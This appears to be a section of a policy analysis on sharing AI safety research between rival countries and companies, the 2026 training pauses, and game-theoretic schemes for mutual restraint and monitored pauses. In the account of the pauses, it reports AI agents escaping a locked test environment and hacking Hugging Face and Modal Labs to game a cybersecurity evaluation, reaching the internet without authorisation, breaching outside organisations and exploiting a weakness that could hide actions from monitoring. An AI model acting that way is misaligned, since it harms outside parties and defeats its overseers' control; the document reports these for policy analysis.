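Safety research crosses borders, including the one between the United States and China. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model checks and corrects answers against a written set of principles. Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using the approach to train its V3 model. The published method was a public good, so DeepSeek could use it for free. The company also reported that the method improved V3's performance on open-ended questions, so the same paper helped a foreign rival with both safety and capability.

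About 40 per cent of the papers that the Emerging Technology Observatory counted had American authors, and about 12 per cent had Chinese authors. Authorship doesn't show who uses the results, so these figures only suggest an American subsidy to the rest of the world. The DeepSeek case is better evidence of who uses them, but it is only one case.

Joint testing has stayed mostly among allies. The British and American AI safety institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in 2024. Later that year, ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Canada, launched an international network of safety institutes. The network, which does not include China, has since run joint tests.

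Companies also share warnings when they have little to lose by it. While testing its own defences in autumn 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the flaw and Brotli's maintainers released fixed versions. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A rival could use this information without learning how to build a stronger model.

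Sharing gets harder when it exposes how a company works. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI admits in its essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it does not know whether other developers follow standards comparable to its own. If even the developers can't tell how careful their rivals are, governments will struggle to tell who is free-riding.

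### A year of pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since a team's lead in that model limits how much safety it can choose.

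In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that competition kept any company from slowing down alone.

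Companies nevertheless held back several times during the year, as the table shows.

| Start (2026) | What the company held back | Length | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's release of Mythos | About four months | The model could exploit hidden software flaws |
| Summer | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Two weeks | OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face |
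| Summer | Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained unauthorised internet access |
| September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in tests |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

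Most of these were responses to something that had gone wrong or to a danger the company had found in its own model. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI did not make the pause depend on what rivals did, and ended it once it thought the repairs were good enough.

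A company that pauses to fix its containment is protecting itself as well as everyone else. In terms of the models, it has learned that its own systems are more dangerous than it thought, so slowing down is now its best response. Such pauses are therefore weak evidence that companies will give up an advantage to reduce the shared risk.

#### Anthropic's delay in November

The last case in the table stands out because Anthropic says no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November until at least January. It did so to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial.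 He writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of that lead over Chinese models.

The real loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research inside Anthropic continued and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News. The company also kept selling new products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

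The same commentary objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The complaint is fair, but Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Even the commentary accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

Anthropic's shares rose by 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News. A major share index added the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show whether investors minded the delay.

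Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit.

### What rivals did

To detect offsetting, a researcher would need to know how much computing power a rival gave to capability research before and after a pause, and how much it would have given without the pause. Companies don't publish the actual amounts, and nobody can observe what a rival would have done without the pause.

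Product launches are poor evidence of how companies respond to a rival's restraint. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. No company can train and test a leading model in two days, so Anthropic must have been preparing the release long before, and the timing does not show that it was exploiting the pause.

It is also too early to judge how rivals have responded to Anthropic's own delay. They could first read about it in the prospectus of 26 October, and most people heard of it on 30 November. A company that started a larger training run to take advantage of the delay would have had few visible results by early December.

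#### Matching a rival's caution

In the clearest case, a company responded to a rival's restraint by copying it. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever other companies did. OpenAI soon made the same commitment. This is the pattern of strategic complements that Fernández Domingos and Han found in their race experiment, and the opposite of offsetting.

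This step was easy to imitate because admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to slow down. The access also fell short of what the companies had promised. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is generally sympathetic to tighter limits, finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

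It is also unclear whether Amodei's essay caused OpenAI's change of direction. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. Both companies had just experienced the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei named as one of his two main reasons for writing. A shared shock may lead two rivals to slow down without either copying the other.

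Within two days of the essay, Altman endorsed the idea of pacing development. He said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs a third AI company, also expressed support. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, disagreed that it needed to.

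In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects caution to spread between companies. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls the result a "Race to the Top", and adds that published safety methods can spread to other companies in the same way.

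The mechanism is plausible, and it gives a company a private reason to be careful that most of the race models leave out. The evidence for it is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that Anthropic's example draws rivals into racing for superintelligence as well as into better safety practices. The better practices don't make up for the added racing if the standard everyone is racing towards is still too low.

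#### Other motives for slowing down

A company may slow down for reasons that have little to do with safety. When Altman made his remarks about a pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 service. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slower pace suits the companies financially because each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

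Critics also suspect the companies of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors. In China, *AI两巨头同时给大模型踩刹车，为紧急避险也为垄断获利？* (2026), a business report on the portal Sina (新浪网), asked whether the two companies were slowing down to avoid an emergency or to profit from a monopoly. It also said both announced training delays on 30 November, whereas Lotz dates OpenAI's delay to September and describes its November essay as a proposal for limits. Chinese readers who believed the monopoly explanation would have no reason to see the pauses as restraint, or to respond with restraint of their own.

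A company can have these motives and still care about safety. But a pause that also saves money is poor evidence of what the company would do if restraint were expensive.

None of the episodes looks like a deliberate attempt to raise risk. Companies did advertise the dangers of their own systems, but they also made repairs and called for limits that would apply to themselves.

### What governments did

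No country paused its AI development in 2026. The companies that held back were all American, and they did so only on particular models, for weeks or months. There is therefore almost no evidence from that year on how one state responds when another holds back.

President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down, though he later signed a voluntary accord with American AI companies and opened a channel to China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether competitors could legally agree to slow down, since competition law could treat such an agreement as a cartel. Companies may therefore forgo some of the restraint they say they want because they fear prosecution, rather than because each hopes to gain while the others wait.

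Opponents of AI regulation often point to foreign rivals. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not pass. Abiri calls the underlying belief, that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, the "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds versions of it in several countries and among AI companies.

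This differs from offsetting because the people making the argument pointed to China's speed, and would presumably have had a weaker case if China had slowed down. They claim that one side's racing justifies the other's, as in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's objection to a full pause has the same form. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, an argument that assumes only that they would continue during a pause, not that they would speed up.

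Abiri thinks the argument for dropping safety rules fails on its own terms, because a lead in AI doesn't last. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. That is a good reason to doubt that dropping the rules brings lasting security. But it won't persuade someone who believes that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything. On that view, a lead of a few months at the right moment would be enough, and a narrow gap makes each month matter more.

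#### The European postponement

A European Union law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties that the AI Act places on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The first of these duties had been due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

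The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before any of the pauses described here, so it can't have been an attempt to exploit them. Worries about competitiveness certainly played a part, but the Commission also proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

The postponed duties mostly concern local harms, such as an unfair decision about a job, rather than cross-border catastrophes. The AI Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the new law did not postpone them.

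## Proposals for sharing the cost and the results of safety research

The proposals below are for governments that accept the danger from AI but still spend too little on safety research, because others get much of the benefit, others might not pay, or a rival might use the results to get ahead. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to join a scheme for sharing the cost.

### Matching grants

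A matching grant counters free-riding by making safety research cheaper for the country that pays for it. If country B funds one unit of research for each unit that country A funds, A gets two units for the cost of one.

In the earlier contribution example, two countries stopped at 69 units of research and a risk of 5 per cent, because another unit would have cost 1 and saved each of them only 1. Suppose each now promises to match the other's spending one for one. A unit of research then costs each country 0.5, so each wants to continue until another unit saves it only 0.5. That happens at the joint optimum of 104 units and a risk of 2.5 per cent, where each country pays 52 in total, including matching.

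The table compares this with a less generous scheme. A country's cost is its spending plus its expected loss.

| Scheme | Research | Risk | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching, spending split equally | 69 | 5% | 85 | 85 |
| Each matches the other one for one | 104 | 2.5% | 77 | 77 |
| Only B matches, adding a tenth of a unit for each of A's | 74 | 4.5% | 113 | 52 |

In the last row, B's small grant makes research slightly cheaper for A than for B. A therefore wants more research than B does and ends up paying for nearly all of it. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) calls this a paradox, in which one-sided matching benefits the donor and harms the recipient unless the donor can commit itself further. Here, A can protect itself by promising to match B one for one. Research is then cheaper for B, so B buys it, and each country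 pays 52 again.

*Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) shows that two countries that choose their own matching rates can reach an efficient total contribution, provided they keep their promises. Identical countries match one for one, but countries with different amounts to lose need different rates. If B has half as much to lose as A, B should add half a unit for each unit A contributes, and A should add two units for each unit B contributes. The risk then falls from 5 per cent to 3.3 per cent, and A's cost falls from 119 to 93. But B's cost rises from 25 to 47, because B previously contributed nothing. B would rather stay out, though A gains enough to compensate it.

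Matching also helps outside donors avoid crowding out the countries' own spending. If a foundation gave 52 units outright, the total would be left at 69. If it instead offered to match the countries' spending one for one, the countries would spend 52, the foundation would add 52, and the total would reach 104.

The main weakness is that each country would prefer not to pay once the other has spent its money, and no authority can force it to pay. Boadway and colleagues cite broken promises of foreign aid and unmet commitments under the Kyoto Protocol. Paying into an independent fund in advance would help. The fund would also need to decide what counts as safety research, since a country could otherwise describe capabilities work as safety work and have its rival pay half the cost.

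### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge, so those who sign need not fear paying alone. In the earlier example, a safety programme costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of two countries. Suppose each country can pledge to run a programme provided the other does too. A country that signs gains 1 if the other also signs, and loses nothing otherwise.

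This works less well if one country would pay for the research anyway. In the contribution example, suppose the contract commits each country to 52 units, for a cost of 77 each. If A refuses to sign and B pays for 69 units alone, A's cost is only 50, so A gains by refusing. A contract for only the 35 units beyond the first 69 avoids this problem, because neither country would buy those alone. Each would spend about 17 and reduce its expected loss by 25. But each would also be tempted to cut its share of the first 69, so the contract would have to prevent those cuts too.

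In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) added a bonus for people who pledge, which the organiser pays along with a refund if too few others join. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pledges $80 towards something worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if the contract succeeds and the bonus if it fails, so pledging is worthwhile either way. The article also cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the supply of public goods.

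*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts are unlikely to raise large sums, because an organiser can rarely identify many people who value the good above some minimum. For AI safety, the organiser would need to approach only a few governments, but they have reason to hide how much they fear a catastrophe. An organiser who misjudged that fear could owe every signatory a bonus.

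*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies an assurance contract to a race between companies. Each company promises to give away part of the enormous profits it would make by winning, but only if all its competitors sign. The smaller prize gives the companies less reason to cut corners, though the contract doesn't pay for safety research.

In the earlier race between two teams, the leader was 0.3 ahead, enmity was 0.5, and the chance of disaster was 40 per cent. Suppose the teams are companies that value money given to charity at 60 per cent of money they keep. If each pledged 53 per cent of the prize to charity, the leader could take full safety precautions without losing the race. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.79, and the other company would gain as well. According to the report, companies have most reason to sign such a pledge when the race is most dangerous,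 but the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise and obstruct enforcement in court.

### A joint laboratory

An international laboratory could pool researchers from several countries and give all of them the results. This would reduce secrecy and duplicated work, but members could still free-ride on one another's payments. If pooling made research in the contribution example 25 per cent more productive, countries choosing their payments separately would reduce the risk to 4 per cent instead of 5, but the best level for the group would also fall, from 2.5 per cent to 2. The laboratory would therefore still need matching grants or fixed membership fees.

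Rivals have run joint projects before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia share, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. They note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. A safety laboratory delayed that long would probably be useless, because AI companies release new models every few months. A member of a joint project could also sabotage it, for instance by hiding a way into a jointly built computer system.

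Governments have more power over companies than over one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because they pay for it upfront and others share the benefit. If a government made them buy insurance from a mutual insurer that they owned together, it would in effect be making them join a research venture. Several governments could impose this rule at once, but each would have to trust the others to enforce it on their own companies.

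### Publishing alignment methods

The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments with AI projects publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, but keep secret what makes their systems more powerful. This would address the waste caused by secrecy, which doubled the remaining risk in the earlier example of two countries with separate systems.

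The essay argues that alignment methods only prevent loss of control and give no advantage over other countries, so a country loses almost nothing by publishing them. This is too strong, as the essay partly concedes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes systems both safer and more useful. The essay suggests leaving out details that would help a rival build stronger systems and, where this is impossible, accepting a small loss. It also predicts that state agencies will publish only if the law requires it, which suggests that the agencies expect to lose more by publishing than the essay claims.

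How much a country can raise its rival's chance of winning by publishing a safety finding and still benefit depends on how bad it thinks losing the race would be. With the payoffs in the first race table, a finding that removes one percentage point of risk raises each country's payoff by 1.8 if both race. Each percentage point it adds to the rival's chance of winning lowers the publishing country's payoff by about 0.4. The country therefore benefits from publishing unless doing so raises the rival's chance by more than about 5 points. If the country considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, the same finding raises its payoff by only 1, and each point added to the rival's chance lowers it by 1.9. Publishing then benefits the country only if the rival's chance rises by less than about half a point.

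Risk compensation is another objection, since a modest safety improvement could lead a rival to deploy a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. The essay does not address this.

Both objections apply to some kinds of research more than others. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of technical safety research and ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying what other AI developers are doing may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon are riskier to share, because they can involve secret information about the weapons.

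The study does not compare the benefits of cooperation in each area, so the safest topics to share may not be the most useful. Verification research does little to improve a company's products, which gives companies less reason to pay for it. Matching grants would therefore be well spent on it.

American and Chinese researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, scientists from these two countries work together more than those from any other two. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign authors. The two governments held their first dedicated talks on AI only in May 2024.

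### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also share technology on condition that the follower stays out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models this bargain between two states. In the model, each discovery brings its owner immediate benefits, and one of them will produce transformative AI, but nobody knows which. The state that makes that discovery first wins the race, and the other is worse off from then on. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

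Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, they go back to competing permanently. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the follower gets tested technology without paying to develop it. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, but they expect the bargain to reduce the pressure to cut corners.

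#### Why the gap matters

A follower close behind has a good chance of winning and won't give it up, while a leader far ahead expects to win anyway and so has little reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. If the gap is one, the follower prefers to race, and if it is three or more, the leader does.

The gap between leader and follower has to be in a middle range for a bargain to work only when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough for the follower to continue its research even with almost no hope of winning. If these advances are worth less, a distant follower may drop out without a bargain, or the leader may share technology just to prevent the follower's accidents. If they are worth too much, a bargain won't work at any gap.

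Higher stakes can make a bargain possible. In the same example, when Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the follower would accept a bargain at any gap, but the leader never offers one because it has less to fear from a race.

#### Why the leader keeps its word

The follower can punish a leader that stops sharing by returning to the race. This threat remains serious because the gap doesn't grow.

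If the leader paid the follower money instead, the gap would widen until the follower was no longer a threat, and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing earlier, while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying sooner, so the agreement would collapse before it began. A single large payment would also fail, because the follower could take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing technology does not. They are least reliable when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off.

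#### Cheating in secret

The agreement can hold without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the follower can do research secretly, but it still has to pay for that research, and an accident would expose it. If transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely enough, the follower does better to keep to the agreement and accept the leader's technology.

In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader therefore hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, and the follower returns to the race if one doesn't arrive. The bargain can still work, but it may end by accident, because a leader that has made no new discoveries for a long time may have nothing left to give, and the follower can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

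Stafford and Trager test these problems separately, so they do not show that the bargain would survive if neither side could monitor the other. They also think that, in practice, states will often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

#### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the treaty's effect is hard to measure. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

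A bargain over AI between the United States and China would be harder to reach than one over nuclear weapons. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons could rely on a powerful ally for protection, but China would have to trust its main rival with transformative AI. Nobody knows how many months of lead equal a gap of two discoveries, so it is also unclear whether the current American lead is in the right range.

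### Subsidies and cheaper computing

Governments could subsidise computing power for safety work, but developers could also use it to build stronger systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster harms every developer.

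If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only when

θ < α/β

Here α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster doubles its computing power for both purposes. The chance falls to 17 per cent if θ is 0.5 but rises to 26 per cent if θ is 2. Nobody has good estimates of these values for the most advanced AI, so it is hard to say whether cheaper computing would help.

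A large enough subsidy to just one developer can remove almost all the risk. The others can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can spend heavily on safety and still win. This assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the developer may keep putting its resources into performance.

Smaller subsidies can do harm, even when they go to the more careful developer. Suppose one developer is more careful because it believes safety is harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising this developer is better than subsidising its rival if the two developers' beliefs differ enough and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, subsidising the careful developer can be the worse choice. The result also does not hold if every developer's system can cause a disaster, which is the more worrying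 case for countries that share the risk.

A developer may instead be more careful because it considers a disaster more harmful than its rival does. Then it is often safer to subsidise the less careful developer. A comfortable lead lets that developer take more precautions, and its careful rival is reluctant to cut corners to catch up. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, the other may cut corners to keep up.

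Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them. They suggest studying subsidies only for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. Fines are another option within a country. Tsoy finds that audits and fines increase companies' safety spending without using public money, but reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase safety spending and profits at the public's expense.

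## Proposals for making restraint mutual

Sharing the cost of safety research does not stop a race. A treaty could make competing countries slow down together, but no higher authority can force a country to sign it or comply with it.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

A treaty is self-enforcing if each member prefers staying in to leaving, given what the others would really do if it left. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett found that such treaties can attract many members only when they achieve little more than the countries would achieve without them. In his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he examines how treaty terms can improve on this result.

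Suppose ten countries sign a treaty and each runs the safety programme from the first section, which costs 3 and is worth 2 to every country. Each country then gets 20 for the 3 it spends. A country that leaves still gets 18 from the other nine programmes and pays nothing, so it gains 1. The nine could threaten to close their programmes, but each would lose 15 by doing so, so nobody would believe them. Countries keep leaving until two remain. Neither of the last two leaves, because the other would then be better off closing its own programme.

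A treaty between the United States and China would have only two members, which helps with enforcement. In the first race table, a country that breaks a joint pause gets 10 if the other keeps pausing. But the other gets −28 by pausing alone and −9 by racing, so it will restart, and the country that cheated ends up with −9 instead of the 0 it would have got from the joint pause. In the game of chicken, the threat to restart is not credible, because a two-way race (−36) is worse than pausing alone (−28). A pause is therefore harder to enforce when both sides believe that a two-way race would be reckless.

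#### Terms that encourage countries to join

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the clause required all ten countries in the example, a country that refused would get 0 instead of 17. This works only if the other nine would let the treaty fail, even though they would gain 15 each by dropping the clause. For AI, the clause could name the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips, since a pause that left out any one of them could easily fail.

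Trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol are another option. In the first race table, a penalty would have to reduce a racing country's payoff by more than 10 (half the value of winning) to make pausing the best response to a rival's pause. It would have to reduce the payoff by more than 19 to make pausing the best choice whatever the rival does.

Members could also share benefits that outsiders don't get, such as safety findings, warnings of accidents or access to chips. In the ten-country example, once two countries have joined, an outsider always gains 1 more by staying out than by joining, so a benefit worth more than 1 would bring everyone in.

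Chips are the most valuable benefit the United States could offer China for joining an AI safety agreement. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Neither the controls nor the possible sales depend on what China does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to join an agreement. Offering chips in return for a pause would also be risky, because a follower with more chips could catch up faster if it cheated.

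### An agreement to pause

Gan models such a pause as a game between a leader and a follower. Each country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at another 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. These invented values give the following payoffs, with the leader's first.

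| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without an agreement both countries race and get 1.0.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower can accept or refuse. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring and then choose whether to pause or secretly advance. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, but they may find a secret programme too late or not at all. If they find one in time, the other country can restart its development, which leaves both with a payoff of 1.0.

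Restarting is worthwhile because a country that keeps waiting gets a payoff of only 0.6. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time, so cheating isn't worthwhile if they have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so a 3 per cent chance of detection each month is enough. This much monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than racing.

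A low chance of detection is enough to deter cheating here only because it makes the expected payoff from cheating lower than the payoff from complying. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wanted to hold that figure to 10 per cent would need six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. Even with monitoring, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, so the pause also depends on each country expecting the other to comply.

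#### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's model, computing power continues to double every six months during the pause. The new chips serve customers or do safety research, but the trailing country's government could secretly switch some of them to capability research. The later it switches, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to catch up, because the leader's AI has not improved during the pause. The gap between the countries looks the same throughout, but the leader has steadily less time to respond to cheating.

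| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 0.70 |

Before monitoring costs, the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. That gain covers the cost of monitoring with a monthly detection chance of about 5.4 per cent, which is enough to deter cheating as long as the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. After month 18.9, the follower needs less time than that. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than cover the cost of inspection.

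Inspectors who would catch cheating in time at the start can therefore be too slow later. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors take 10 months to notice, the follower will already have caught up.

The date depends on the terms of the agreement and on how similar the rivals are.

| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
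| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | It never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer for both countries. Gan's simulations suggest that it cuts the remaining risk of a three-year pause by about a third. If the 10 per cent risk in the game falls in proportion, to 6.8 per cent, each country's payoff from cooperating is 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring. The agreement has to commit both countries to the research and provide for verifying it, so that a country that cheats loses the benefit.

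With cheaper monitoring, cooperation in Gan's game lasts until the game ends at month 31.8. From then on, a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule at the end of the 36-month pause.

Similar rivals find it hardest to cooperate, because a follower that can do its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. With as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An agreement between two such countries could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much. If the countries are also equal in capability, the outcome depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months' progress, but never starts if it is six.

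#### How far to trust the dates

These results depend on the payoffs, and nobody knows the real ones. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those from the takeoff model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. Restarting is then worth −0.2 to the leader, while waiting is worth at least 0, so the leader would not restart in response to cheating, and no amount of monitoring can deter it. The same problem arises in the game of chicken. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

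A smaller danger doesn't help either. If the takeoff model's chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, the threat to restart works from the beginning, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in the takeoff model, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish first, because it does research much faster once it restarts. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower has little reason to cheat. The game also counts monitoring only as an expense, although Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

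The exact figures in months are therefore not very reliable. The explanation for them is more convincing, and it suggests limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use, an obvious remedy that Gan does not model.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a mutual slowdown comes from the AI Futures Project, the group whose example Gan took several numbers from. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario called Plan A, which the group thinks should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

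In Gan's summary of the timetable, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited data centres and make their research transparent.

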